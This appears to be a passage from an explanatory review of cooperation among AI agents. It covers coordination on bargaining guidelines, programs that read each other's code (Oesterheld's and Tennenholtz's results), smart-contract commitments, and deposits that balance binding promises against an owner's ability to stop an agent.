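Deployers could adopt written guidelines without waiting for new training methods, since an agent's instructions can strongly affect how it plays. An agreement to use the same guidelines would also need little enforcement, because once both sides follow them, neither gains by switching alone.

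One reason each developer may wait to adopt a common rule is that it hopes its rivals will adopt the one it prefers. Suppose that over 12 generations of agents, a developer gets 3 per generation if everyone uses its rule, 2 if everyone uses its rival's and nothing if the rules clash. If it accepts the rival's rule now, it gets 24. If it holds out and the rival gives in after three generations, it gets 9 × 3 = 27. But the rival can make the same calculation, and if neither gives in for six generations, even the winner gets only 18.

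A developer with a clear lead could prevent incompatible rules by choosing first, since the others would do better to adapt than to clash. In a close race, developers may commit to different rules before seeing their rivals' choices. Torges suggests tournaments where different companies' systems bargain with one another before release, so that developers discover incompatible rules while the stakes are low. Requiring each new system to work with existing ones would also help, but it might encourage developers to rush to set the rule. The argument relies on a simple model and analogies with people, not on tests of AI systems.

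### Programs that can read each other's code

People can't inspect each other's intentions, but a computer program could in principle read another program's code before choosing what to do. This makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the first section's payoffs, two copies get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

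But one extra space in the code would make the programs defect against each other. A more flexible program might run the other one and copy its choice. If both programs do this, however, they keep simulating each other and never finish. In 2019, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed solving this by having the program, some small fraction of the time (say 5%), cooperate without running the other. Two such programs always cooperate, because their chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average with a program that cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that choice. A program that always defects would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against such a program, much less than the 3 from cooperating.

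These results come from proofs about simple programs and are hard to apply to today's agents. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell what it will do by reading them. Developers also keep those numbers secret. Even if one company showed another its agent's code, the second company would need to know that the agent was actually running that code. Reading the code also doesn't determine how the agents should divide the gains. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can sustain almost any division that leaves each player at least as well off as it could make itself alone, so one program might still be written to accept only a 70–30 split and the other only 50–50.

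Smaller commitments are more practical. An agent can put a single promise into a smart contract, a blockchain program that makes a payment when certain conditions are met. The other agent then needs to check only the contract, not the agent that wrote it. Chan and colleagues expect such software to be more useful in the near term than threats or social pressure, because nobody knows how reliably language models respond to those.

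A binding commitment can conflict with a person's ability to stop an agent. Other agents have little reason to trust a promise that the owner can cancel for free, but if the owner can't cancel at all, an agent that has misunderstood its instructions could give away a large sum. A deposit that the owner forfeits if the promise is broken is a reasonable compromise. A large enough deposit removes the temptation to defect, as a penalty would, and still lets the owner stop the agent for a known price.

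Someone still has to establish whether an agent kept its promise. A smart contract can itself check that a payment arrived, but if the agents agreed on a roof repair, the contract needs a reliable person or sensor to report whether the roof still leaks.
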